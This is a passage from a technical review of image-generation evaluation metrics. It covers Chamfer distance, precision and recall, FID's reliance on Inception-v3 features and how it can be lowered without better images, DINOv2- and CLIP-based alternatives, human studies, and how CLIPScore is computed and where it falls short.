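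On the damaged web photographs, Chamfer-Fidelity rose steadily from 31.4 to 35.0. On the growing subsets, Chamfer-Coverage fell from 10.57 to 9.56. With 100,000 images in each set and the features already extracted, the Chamfer computation took 4 seconds, compared with 26 for FID and 52 for precision and recall.

### How far these objections go

The pentagons show that two sets can get perfect scores without matching, but they have only five and six points, far too few for balls to follow a shape. Vashist and colleagues count it in Chamfer distance's favour that it isn't zero for the pentagons. However, it isn't zero for two samples from the same distribution either, since real ImageNet images scored 10.59 against other real ImageNet images.

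The damage test is harsher on the balls than ordinary use would be. Each damaged photograph was compared with a set that contained its original, so it counted as realistic unless the noise moved it further than the distance from the original to its third nearest neighbour. That distance is large with only 5,000 very different photographs. A generator's images have no originals in the reference set. Even so, the result shows that precision can stay high despite damage that anyone would notice. When Vashist and colleagues repeated the test with ImageNet photographs and Inception features, precision fell only to 0.96, but density fell 18%, from 1.13 to 0.93. That is close to the 20% rise in Chamfer-Fidelity, so the complaint doesn't hold for density in that setting.

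Recall arguably should stay flat here, because the three subsets are samples of different sizes from the same source, and a score that describes the source shouldn't depend on sample size. That dependence is one of the main complaints against FID, and Chamfer-Coverage has it too. Recall stays flat because a larger sample has more balls and each one is smaller. But someone judging a fixed collection of images, such as a synthetic training set, may well want a score that improves as the collection grows.

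Coverage would already do that. Vashist and colleagues left it out of this experiment, but Naeem and colleagues' formula gives 0.50, 0.75 and 0.83 for the three subsets. The formula is reliable here, since swapping the two sets gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.17, exactly the values that Vashist and colleagues report for "symmetric precision", a variant that also draws balls around the generated images.

Recall can be misleadingly high when there are few generated images. *M3-Score* (2026) randomly removed 80% of a set of generated medical scans, and recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308 with features from one layer of the network. The remaining scans were further apart, so their balls grew and took in more real scans. Across all twelve layers tested, recall rose and coverage fell. *CADMA* (2026) argues more generally that recall-style scores can be high for a generator that covers the real images poorly.

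In the appendix to the Chamfer paper, Vashist and colleagues altered 50,000 real ImageNet images in known ways and compared them with 10,000 others, using Inception features and *k* = 3.

| The 50,000 images | Precision | Recall | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 1,000 classes | 0.757 | 0.711 | 10.09 |
| 90% of them from 100 of the classes | 0.768 | 0.740 | 11.14 |
| From 500 classes only | 0.754 | 0.558 | 11.23 |
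| From 100 classes only | 0.752 | 0.362 | 12.99 |
| 10,000 different images, five copies of each | 0.756 | 0.000 | 10.53 |

Recall falls when classes disappear, and precision correctly stays the same. But recall doesn't fall in proportion to the missing classes, since a set with a tenth of the classes keeps half of its recall. The zero in the last row is an artifact of the method. If every image has four exact copies, its third nearest neighbour is at distance 0, so its ball has radius 0. The zero still helps detect a generator that returns 10,000 stored photographs five times each, which gets a good FID.

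The second row shows the serious failure, because recall rose while 900 classes nearly vanished. Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, explain that a better estimate wouldn't fix this, because a single precision and a single recall measure only which images a generator could produce, not how often it produces them. Two bell curves of the same width have a true precision and recall of 1 however far apart they are, because their tails never end. The ball scores do fall when one curve moves away, but only because a finite sample rarely contains points from the tails.

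The same group proposes returning to Sajjadi and colleagues' whole curve and estimating it better. In *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) find each test image's nearest neighbours in the combined real and generated sets, and check whether real or generated images are more common among them. They keep the test images separate from the images used as neighbours, and let *k* grow with the square root of the sample size. For 50,000 images the square root is about 224, far larger than a *k* of 3.

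Chamfer distance detects the lost variety in every row of the table, but one odd real image can make a bad generator score better under it too. In the example of points on a line, the generated points at 0.5, 1.5, 14 and 15 are 0.5, 0.5, 4 and 5 from the nearest real point, so Chamfer-Fidelity is 2.5. Without the real outlier at 10, it would be 6.5. The score also favours typical images. The one-step generator iMeanFlow got a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.50, slightly better than the 10.59 for real photographs under the same settings. Chamfer distance has no fixed scale, so a reader can't tell whether 10.5 is good without knowing what real images score.

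### The reference subset and *k* in current ImageNet papers

ImageNet papers generally depart from the 2019 recipe of 50,000 real images and VGG-16 features. Vashist and colleagues say the standard protocol uses 10,000 real images as the reference, and they credit it to *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. That paper's evaluation code uses Inception features and a default *k* of 3, and researchers usually run it on 50,000 generated images. They can change *k* without showing it in their results table.

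The effect of *k* on precision and recall is larger than most differences between models. For the same 10,000 iMeanFlow images, precision was 0.52 with *k* = 1, 0.78 with *k* = 3 and 0.95 with *k* = 10. Recall rose from 0.44 to 0.70 to 0.91, while density hardly changed (1.06, 1.08 and 1.07). Coverage rose from 0.50 to 0.88 to 1.00, almost exactly what the formula predicts for a perfect generator, so at this sample size coverage didn't separate the model's images from real ones.

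The first row of the table above uses the standard protocol's settings, so its values are a better yardstick than 1. Real ImageNet images get a precision of about 0.76 and a recall of about 0.71. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues interpret recall as roughly the fraction of the training set that a generator can reproduce, but by that interpretation even real ImageNet images would miss more than a quarter of ImageNet. A model with a precision of 0.80 places a larger share of its images inside the balls than real photographs do, most likely because it avoids unusual images, and its recall will show how much variety it lost by doing so.

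## Testing what Inception-v3 features register and what they miss

FID, KID and the precision and recall in most ImageNet papers all depend on what Inception-v3 learned from sorting photographs into ImageNet's classes.

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022) gave several reasons to doubt that Inception-v3 features are suited to computing FID. Training did not reward the network for keeping detail that didn't help it choose a class. The pooling layer is one linear step away from the raw class values, so its 2,048 numbers hold nearly the same information as the class predictions. Earlier research had also found that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. Feature spaces that match human perception well have about 6 million numbers per image, partly because they record where each feature occurs, and pooling discards this information.

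### Which parts of an image change FID

To find out which parts of a picture affect FID, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured what happens when one image joins a large set:

1. Compute the mean and covariance for 50,000 real images and 49,999 generated ones.
2. Run one more generated image through Inception-v3 and keep the 8 by 8 grid of features that the pooling layer would average.
3. Add the image to the generated set's statistics and compute FID.
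4. Calculate how strongly FID would react to a small change in each of the 2,048 features, and use the results as weights.
5. Add up the weighted features at each grid position and enlarge the grid into a heatmap over the image.

In a test on faces from a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ, the areas with the most influence on FID were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception-v3 assigns a portrait to a class for something else in the picture, such as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard". The heatmaps of influence on FID matched the area that the top predicted class would occupy, although the method that produced them doesn't use the predictions. Averaging over 50,000 images gave the same result.

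ImageNet does have several cat classes. On generated cats, the heatmaps mostly covered the animal, with some weight on background objects such as washbasins.

To get a low FID on faces, then, a generator has to produce about the right number of pictures that Inception-v3 would label "seat belt". Getting this number wrong may raise FID more than crooked eyes would.

### Lowering FID by picking different images

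If FID depends so heavily on class predictions, giving generated images the same mix of predicted classes as real ones should lower it even when no image gets better. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this with StyleGAN2 models for five datasets. They counted how many of 50,000 real images fell into each ImageNet class, then drew generated images until they had the same number in each class, discarding any whose class was already full. FID fell by 8% to 11%.

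That could be a real improvement, since a set with the right share of bow ties matches FFHQ more closely. The researchers therefore recomputed the Fréchet distance with features from other networks. With ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, the distance fell by 3% to 11%. With CLIP's image network, which learned from captions, it fell by at most 2%.

In a stronger version of the test, they generated 250,000 images per dataset, gave each image a weight, and searched for the weights that minimised FID. They then drew 50,000 of these images at random, using the weights as probabilities, without changing the generators.

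| Dataset | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | Change with CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| LSUN Cat | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| LSUN Car | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| LSUN Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| AFHQ-v2 Dog | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

The researchers compared the 10% of faces with the largest weights to the 10% with the smallest. Both groups contained realistic and visibly flawed faces in about equal numbers, whereas a new generator that cut FID by 60% would count as a major advance and produce visibly better images. KID also fell for the reweighted sets, although the researchers had not optimised it.

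Kynkäänniemi and colleagues concede that the small drops in the CLIP column could reflect a slight real gain. But CLIP's features also register hats and ties, so a large improvement in the mix of images should have produced larger drops.

A few classes per image produced most of the effect. Matching only which few classes ranked highest for each face lowered FID quickly but hardly changed the CLIP version. Matching classes from the middle of the ranking had much less effect.

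A generator can also learn by accident to reproduce the details that FID depends on. This may happen in Projected GAN, a 2021 training method in which the network that tells real images from generated ones uses features from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared a model trained this way with StyleGAN2 when the two had about the same FID and recall on faces. The Projected GAN faces had many more distortions, and their Fréchet distance with CLIP features was much worse. A human study by the method's developers had already found its faces worse and less varied. Similarly, *BRICS* (2023) reports that Projected GAN had the lowest FID and the highest Inception Score of the methods compared but the worst Fréchet distance with CLIP features.

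### How often 41 generators fooled people

The resampling experiments show that FID can be wrong, but they don't show how often it is wrong for real models. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) examined that question in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 generators, including GANs, diffusion models and older types, each trained on one of CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ or LSUN Bedroom.

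More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers, with at least 25 people judging each model's images. Each participant saw 200 images one at a time, half of them real, and decided whether each was real or fake. Forty practice images came first, and the correct answer appeared after every choice. The human error rate is the share of the 200 images that people got wrong, which would be 50% if nobody could tell a model's images from real ones.

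The researchers also computed FD-DINOv2, which is the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features in place of Inception features. Its values run much higher than FID's. These are seven of their 11 ImageNet models:

| Model | Type | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 2.80 | 79 | 28.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 215 | 15.3% |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 228 | 21.2% |
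| LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 112 | 30.9% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 401 | 15.8% |
| ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 203 | 26.6% |
| DiT-XL/2, stronger guidance | Diffusion | 17.24 | 99 | 33.0% |

DiT-XL/2 and StyleGAN-XL have nearly the same FID, but people trying to tell real images from generated ones made almost twice as many mistakes on DiT's images. Of the 11 models, the one that fooled people most often had the worst FID. People made the most mistakes on images from diffusion models on every dataset except FFHQ, where diffusion models and GANs fooled them about equally often.

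People judged only realism, so the diffusion models might have had poor FIDs because their images were too alike. Stein and colleagues checked this with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a set from how similar their features are. Within each ImageNet class, GigaGAN's diversity was further from the training data's than most diffusion models' was, yet GigaGAN had a better FID than five of the six diffusion models. The researchers also checked whether people were calling photographs fake simply for being unusual, and found no sign of it.

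The strongly guided DiT model is an exception, because strong guidance does reduce variety, which accounts for some of its poor FID. FD-DINOv2 also scores it worse than the ordinary DiT, though not by much. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their replacement metric weights fidelity more heavily than diversity.

### Nine feature networks compared

Stein and colleagues repeated the calculations with nine networks. Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt learned from labelled images, and ConvNeXt used a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes. Most of the others learned without class labels. MAE and data2vec learn by filling in hidden parts of images, and DINOv2 learns by matching its outputs for two views of the same image.

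The choice of network mattered far more than the choice of distance. With any one network, the ordinary Fréchet distance, its version extrapolated to an infinite sample and the kernel distance behind KID gave almost the same ranking of the models. None of them tracked the human error rate well with Inception features, except on CIFAR-10, but they did much better with CLIP, DINOv2 or MAE features. SwAV, which an earlier paper had proposed as the replacement for Inception-v3, did poorly.

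Heatmaps helped explain the differences. ConvNeXt's heatmaps, much like Inception-v3's, concentrated on one object in the scene, so a newer classifier with more classes doesn't solve the problem. CLIP's centred on the main objects, perhaps because captions rarely describe texture. MAE's heatmaps spread over textures and shapes, often with less weight on the subject. DINOv2's heatmaps covered the whole scene and still highlighted the important objects, which is part of why Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2.

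The paper's appendix lists the scores and human error rates of all 41 models, so anyone can check how closely each score's ranking of the models matches the ranking by human error rate. In this table, 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Dataset | Models | Rank correlation for FID | Rank correlation for FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
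| ImageNet | 11 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
| LSUN Bedroom | 8 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| FFHQ | 9 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 mostly fixes the disagreement with human judgements. The ImageNet and bedroom results strongly support this, but the results for FFHQ faces don't. There, StyleGAN2-ada ranked third of nine models in the human study but eighth by FD-DINOv2. With so few models per dataset, one or two can change a correlation a lot, but nothing in the face results favours DINOv2 over Inception-v3.

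Even when precision was computed with better networks than Inception-v3, high precision often did not coincide with a high human error rate, and Stein and colleagues prefer the Fréchet distance for judging fidelity.

### Checking for copied training images

Stein and colleagues also checked whether the models with the best FD-DINOv2 achieved their scores by copying training images. For each generated image, they found the nearest training image by pixel distance, then divided that distance by the training image's average distance to its own nearest neighbours in the training set. A very low ratio indicates a copy.

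On CIFAR-10, most of the generators produced some exact copies of training images. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of exact copying on the other three datasets. On ImageNet, fewer than 0.5% of DiT-XL/2's images closely matched a training photograph in content without being identical to it. The check would not catch a model that pasted together parts of several photographs.

Automatic tests for memorisation did worse. Stein and colleagues tried three on the CIFAR-10 models. Two gave nearly the same results when the researchers replaced the training images with test images that the models had never used, so those tests were responding to something other than copying. The third correlated poorly with the number of copies the researchers had found. They recommend the pixel check, even though it needs tuning by hand for each dataset.

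### Muse, random codes and CMMD

In 2024, Jayasumana and five colleagues at Google reported an even sharper disagreement for Muse, a text-to-image model that builds an image over repeated passes. They compared the full model, which makes 24 passes at low resolution and 8 at high resolution, with a version stopped after 20 low-resolution and 3 high-resolution passes. Both versions used the same random seeds, so each pair of images had similar content. Three raters judged each pair for 1,633 prompts, and a version won a pair if at least two raters preferred its image.

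The full model won 92.5% of the pairs and the shortened one 6.9%. But the shortened model had a better FID, 18.42 against 21.40, and a better KID. Since KID makes no Gaussian assumption, the more likely cause of the disagreement is the Inception features that both scores use.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the raters judged images for one set of prompts and FID was computed on images for COCO captions. That difference seems unlikely to explain so large a reversal. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) also found a similar disagreement: CogView2 had the best FID, but human raters ranked it third for fidelity and Stable Diffusion first.

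Jayasumana's team also tested a kind of damage that Heusel and colleagues' 2017 tests hadn't covered. They used VQGAN, a network that compresses an image into a grid of codes and rebuilds the image from them. Before rebuilding Muse's images, they gave each code a 20% chance of being swapped for a random one. The damage was clearly visible, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. When they damaged COCO photographs in the same way and used the clean originals as the reference, FID still improved over the first few levels of damage.

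Their alternative is CMMD, which stands for CLIP Maximum Mean Discrepancy. It follows the same steps as KID, but with CLIP's image vectors and a different formula for similarity:

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\cdot 10^2}\right)$$

The researchers multiply the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read, and lower scores are better. With this similarity measure, the true distance between two distributions is 0 only if they are identical, so a set of images can't reach a perfect score just by matching a few moments. The estimate has no sample-size bias. Computing it for two sets of 30,000 feature vectors took 0.07 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for the Fréchet distance.

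CMMD ranked the two Muse versions correctly, at 0.721 for the full model and 0.951 for the shortened one, and rose to 1.190 when the researchers damaged the full model's images. FID also worsened over Muse's successive passes and over the last two of 100 Stable Diffusion steps, while CMMD improved.

### Training generators on the Fréchet distance

The human studies by Stein and colleagues and by Jayasumana cover generators from 2023 and early 2024. In April 2026, Yang and colleagues ran a more demanding test of FID by training current ImageNet generators to lower it.

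A reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, but a training step can handle only about a thousand. So the researchers kept running averages of the feature statistics over many batches, computed the Fréchet distance from those averages, and adjusted the generator using only the newest 1,024 images. Without the running averages, training made FID worse.

They started with a small model that generates a 256-pixel image in one step. They trained separate copies of it against the features of different networks, and measured each copy with FID and a new score called FDr⁶. For one network φ, FDr is a ratio:

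$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi = \frac{\text{Fréchet distance from generated to training images}}{\text{Fréchet distance from validation to training images}}$$

Real validation photographs therefore score 1, and higher scores are worse. FDr⁶ is the average of this ratio over Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP 2 (trained, like CLIP, on images and text). The division is necessary because raw distances differ enormously between networks. Validation photographs have a raw distance of 57 with ConvNeXt-v2 features and 0.04 with MAE features.

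| Features used in training | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP 2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |

Training a copy of the model on Inception features lowered its FID to 0.81, less than half the score of real validation photographs. Vashist and colleagues measured a slightly higher FID, 0.85, for 50,000 photographs from the training set, though the two teams may have processed their images differently. When the researchers who trained the copies compared samples, they found that this copy's images looked better than the starting model's but were not the best. Copies trained on newer networks produced objects with better structure, even though several of them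 had a worse FID than the starting model.

FID and FDr⁶ conflict most clearly for the copy trained on SigLIP features, whose FID more than doubled while its FDr⁶ fell by over half. Part of that fall comes from training on SigLIP, which is one of the six networks in the FDr⁶ average. But the SigLIP-trained copy still has the lowest average ratio when both SigLIP and Inception-v3 are left out. Over the other four networks, the average is 6.7 for that copy, 9.6 for the Inception-trained copy and 12.3 for the starting model.

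FID can improve while FDr⁶ gets worse. Training on Inception features turned a generator that normally takes 50 steps into a one-step model. Its FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76, but its FDr⁶ worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. In the deliberately extreme run that reached an Inception Score of 660, FID also improved, but FDr⁶ worsened to 50.66.

### The 2026 human study and the limits of FDr⁶

Yang and colleagues then collected 2,929 votes from 17 people. For each vote, a person compared two unlabelled grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and either picked the grid with the higher visual fidelity or declared a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side.

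Voters preferred the trained models to their starting models for all three types of generator. In a separate set of comparisons, they preferred real validation photographs to images from every generator. The strongest generator had an FID of 0.77, better than the photographs' 1.68, but an FDr⁶ of 1.89, worse than the photographs' 1.00. FDr⁶ therefore matched the voters' preference between that generator and the photographs, and FID did not.

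The study had only 17 participants, and all its trained models had used SigLIP, Inception and MAE features together. No vote compared a model trained only on Inception features with one trained only on SigLIP features, so the evidence that the model with the lowest FID didn't produce the best images is still the researchers' own inspection of the samples.

FDr⁶ shares FID's limitation of using only means and covariances, and networks with large ratios dominate its average. For the starting model, SigLIP and CLIP account for two thirds of the total. Training can also give a generator a better score than real photographs on networks other than Inception-v3. The strongest generator in the human study has a ratio of 0.35 with MAE features, so by that measure its images are closer to the training set than real ones are. Yang and colleagues believe that some flaws go undetected by every network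 they tried, and they don't offer FDr⁶ as a replacement for human evaluation.

### Medical scans and other images far from ImageNet

A portrait usually contains something that Inception-v3 has a class for, such as a tie, but a brain scan doesn't. The class the network assigns to a scan is therefore arbitrary, and there is little reason to expect the features that determine that class to register a missing lesion or a misplaced ventricle.

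*M3-Score*, from September 2026, describes FID as still the most frequently reported score in medical image synthesis. KID has the same weakness on scans because it also uses Inception-v3 features. CMMD's features come from a model trained on a much larger and more varied collection of images, but those are also mainly ordinary pictures.

*MRI Image Generation Based on Text Prompts* (2025) computes the Fréchet distance with both Inception-v3 and the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. A generator that scores badly on both probably has a real fault, but good scores on both are weaker evidence that it works well, since neither network was built for scans and both could miss the same error. The smaller CLIP networks, including ViT-B/32, also matched human judgment less closely than ViT-L/14 in Stein and colleagues' ImageNet tests. In 2023, Stein and colleagues left open whether DINOv2 does better on medical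 or astronomical images, because all four of their datasets showed everyday things.

### The case for keeping Inception features

Inception-v3 takes little compute to run, but this is less of an advantage than it used to be. On one older graphics card, Stein and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to extract features from 50,000 images with the DINOv2 network they recommend, and about 4 minutes with a smaller version that gave similar model rankings. On Google's chips, Jayasumana's team measured almost the same time per batch for Inception-v3 and CLIP.

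The better argument for keeping FID is comparability. Researchers have published FIDs since 2017, many of them computed with the same Inception file, so anyone who switches to FD-DINOv2 has to recompute the score for every older model they want to compare with. Yang and colleagues did this for FDr⁶ by generating 50,000 new images from each competing model.

FID is also a good guide in some settings. On CIFAR-10 it ordered 13 generators almost exactly as people did. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cut FID by two thirds without improving the images, but they still found that a very high value reliably indicates failed training. They also consider FID dependable for following one training run, and think that gains from adjusting a model's settings usually reflect better images. They based this partly on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 models. FID is less dependable for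 comparing very different architectures or training methods, because one of them may happen to reproduce ImageNet-related details better.

Replacements for Inception-v3 features can also give misleading results. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) shows a set of images for one prompt that neither FID nor CMMD ranked as people did. Switching to DINOv2 didn't remove the reference-dataset effect that Lee and Pak found.

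Scores based on DINOv2 may now favor generators built on its features, as happened with ImageNet classifiers and Projected GAN. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tests a new sampling method on generators including SeFi-Image, which works in a space built on DINOv2 features. On COCO, the new method had the best FD-DINOv2 with SeFi-Image, but its CMMD was worse than the original sampler's (0.602 against 0.559). The paper treats CMMD as the more independent score in this case because DINOv2 had a part in making the images.

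## Computing CLIPScore to measure how well an image matches its prompt

CLIPScore compares each image with its own prompt, so it is the only one of these scores that would fall if someone shuffled a text-to-image model's images among its prompts. The comparison's accuracy depends on CLIP, the pair of networks that turns the image and the text into vectors.

### How CLIP learned to match images with captions

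The OpenAI researchers who built CLIP collected its 400 million image-caption pairs by running 500,000 web searches for common words, word pairs and names and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each. They then trained an image network and a text network together by repeating four steps:

1. Take a batch of N pairs and run every image and caption through its network.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every image vector with every text vector. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
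3. For each image, turn its N cosines into probabilities, one per caption, that add up to 1. Do the same for each caption across the N images.
4. Adjust both networks to raise the probability of each true partner.

Gomes, Zerva and Martins (2025), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, write out the quantity that training reduces, which is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

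$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\left(\ln p_i + \ln q_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}, \qquad q_i = \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ki}/\tau)}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the true caption for image *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the probability of the true image for caption *i*. *s*ᵢₖ is the cosine between image *i* and caption *k*, and τ is a small positive number that magnifies the differences between cosines.

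Suppose a batch contains two image-caption pairs, a dog on a beach and a birthday cake, and each image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other. With τ = 0.01, about the value in the released CLIP models, the probability of the right caption is 0.99995. If the gap between the two cosines were only 0.02, the probability would still be 0.88. The training loss therefore depends on differences between cosines, and a matching pair doesn't need a cosine near 1. Hessel and colleagues generally saw cosines between about 0 and 0.4.

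The example also shows a weakness, because the nouns alone can distinguish the dog caption from the cake caption. Captions such as "a dog chasing a boy" and "a boy chasing a dog" rarely appear in the same batch, so encoding who chases whom does little to reduce the training loss.

### From the cosine to the score

CLIPScore takes five steps:

1. Shrink the image to 224 by 224 pixels and run it through CLIP's image network, which gives a vector *v*.
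2. Put "A photo depicts" in front of the text and run it through the text network, which gives a vector *c*.
3. Compute the cosine of the two vectors.
4. Replace a negative cosine with 0 and multiply by 2.5.
5. Average the results over all the pairs.

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

A pair with a cosine of 0.30 scores 0.75 and a pair with a cosine of 0.22 scores 0.55, so the mean score for the two is 0.65.

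Hessel and colleagues chose the factor of 2.5 only to stretch the usual range of cosines to roughly 0 to 1. A cosine above 0.4 gives a score above 1. They never saw a negative cosine, so the cut-off at zero is only a precaution.

### Why one pair can score 0.75 or 30

Many text-to-image papers multiply the cosine by 100, so a cosine of 0.30 is reported as 30. TorchMetrics, a common library of evaluation code, does this too. Its documentation page, Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, gives the formula as max(100 × cosine, 0). Multiplying a score that uses the 2.5 multiplier by 40 converts it to this scale.

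The score can range from 0 to 100, but an image and a text rarely score above 40. In an example on the documentation page, an image of random pixels scores 24.4 against "a photo of a cat".

*JoLT* (2026), a paper on generating high-resolution images, reports CLIPScore on both scales in one table. The same images score 0.810 with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and 30.51 with the larger ViT-L/14. If 0.810 includes the factor of 2.5, the underlying cosines are 0.324 and 0.305. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a paper on cultural bias in image generators, reports values between 3.0 and 3.4, which fit neither scale.

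The version of CLIP matters as well. Gomes, Zerva and Martins computed CLIPScore for photo captions with 19 published versions and compared the scores with human ratings. They used Kendall's τ (unrelated to the τ in CLIP's training), which is 100 when the score and the ratings put every two captions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Four of the versions show the pattern on two collections of ratings:

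| CLIP version | Training pairs | Flickr8K-Expert | VICR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.4 billion | 51.5 | 67.1 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 0.4 billion | 53.0 | 68.9 |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 54.5 | 72.6 |
| Apple ViT-H/14, 378-pixel images | 5 billion | 56.6 | 74.4 |

Larger CLIP models trained on more data agree better with human judgments, but common packages still default to one of two OpenAI models. TorchMetrics uses ViT-L/14, and *CLIP Score for PyTorch*, a separate package on PyPI, has used ViT-B/32 since April 2025. Two teams that compute a CLIP score with default settings can therefore get numbers from different models.

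The choice of CLIP network can affect whether one system scores clearly higher than another. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026) used many CLIP-style networks to score systems that turn text into 3D objects. With ViT-B/32, the best system led the runner-up by 0.91 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 1.73. With ViT-L/14, the lead was 0.07 points, and the interval of −1.04 to 1.05 included zero.

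The prefix "A photo depicts" has a smaller effect. Hessel and colleagues found that it slightly improved agreement with human ratings, and that "A photo of" also worked well. The TorchMetrics formula has no prefix. If a prompt asks for a watercolour or a logo, the prefix adds a false claim, so leaving it out is defensible. A paper should report whether it used a prefix, along with the CLIP version and the multiplier.

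### Tests on captions of real photographs

Hessel and colleagues built CLIPScore to grade captions of real photographs, and they tested it on that task first. On Flickr8K-Expert, a set of 5,664 image-caption pairs that people had rated from 1 to 4, its τ with the human ratings was 51.2. SPICE, an older score, reached 44.9. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in human captions of the same photograph, while CLIPScore uses no human captions. CLIPScore's lead was wider on two other sets of ratings, with a τ of 34.4 against 24.4 on one and 53.8 against 40.3 on the other.

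In another test, the researchers used captions with one noun swapped for a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. SPICE did so 75.5% of the time with one human reference caption and 86.1% with four.

To check that CLIP hadn't memorised pictures from the web, CLIPScore's developers gathered 250 of their own photographs that had never been online, got two machine-written captions for each, and voted on which was more accurate. CLIPScore picked the majority's choice for 86% of the photographs. The voters agreed with each other 93% of the time, and always picking the shorter caption would have matched the majority 72% of the time.

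RefCLIPScore, the variant that brings in human captions, is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the cosine between the candidate caption and the most similar human caption *r*:

$$\text{RefCLIPScore} = \text{H-mean}\left(\text{CLIPScore}(c,v),\ \max\left(\max_{r}\cos(c,r),\, 0\right)\right)$$

RefCLIPScore is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the highest cosine similarity between the caption and any reference caption. If CLIPScore is 0.75 and that cosine is 0.85, RefCLIPScore is 0.80. It raised the correlation with human ratings on Flickr8K-Expert (Kendall's τ, scaled by 100) to 53.0. It adds nothing for comparing image generators, because the added term compares two texts and is the same whatever image the generator makes.

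CLIPScore did worse with captions that do more than describe the image. For news photographs, it agreed with people's choice between two captions 65% of the time, compared with 93% for an older score that counts matching words. Many of the news captions depended on facts not visible in the picture. When people chose between a plain description and a livelier comment, they found the comment more engaging 65% of the time, but CLIPScore favoured the description 80% of the time.

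### Scoring the image instead of the caption

All of these tests varied the text for a fixed real image, whereas text-to-image evaluation compares generated images for a fixed prompt. Ratings of captions can't show whether CLIPScore falls when a generator draws a hand with six fingers, because the photographs had ordinary hands.

Choosing between images also seems to be harder for CLIP than choosing between captions. Winoground is a set of puzzles, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A score passes the text test if it picks the right caption for both images, and the image test if it picks the right image for both captions. Guessing passes either test 25% of the time. *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) reports that CLIPScore with ViT-L/14 passed the text test on 30.8% of the puzzles and the image test on only 11.5%. People passed each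 test nearly 90% of the time.

A score can do worse than guessing if some images have higher cosines than others whatever the caption. For example:

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Image B | 0.26 | 0.27 |

In each row, the image has its highest cosine with its own caption, so CLIP passes the text test. In both columns, image A has the highest cosine, so CLIP fails the image test. Comparing two generators on the same prompt means comparing cosines within a column, so the generator that scores higher may be the one whose images have higher cosines with almost any caption.

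The generator may also miss the same distinctions as CLIPScore. Ganz and Elad (2024) point out in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* that some generators process their prompts with CLIP's own text network. If that network gives nearly the same output for "a red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue cube on a red sphere", the generator may draw the wrong one, and CLIPScore may not fall.

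### Distorted images that keep their score

Web captions usually describe what a picture shows and seldom mention that it is grainy or that a face looks wrong, so training on them gave CLIP little signal about such flaws.

Ganz and Elad tested this by blending random noise into pictures from Imagic, a model that edits images according to a text. With ViT-B/32, adding noise raised the score until noise made up about 45% of the blend. (Their printed formula swaps the two shares, but the rest of their description fits only if the 45% is noise.) Images of pure noise had an average cosine of 0.203 with the texts, compared with 0.303 for Imagic's pictures and 0.274 for the unedited photographs.

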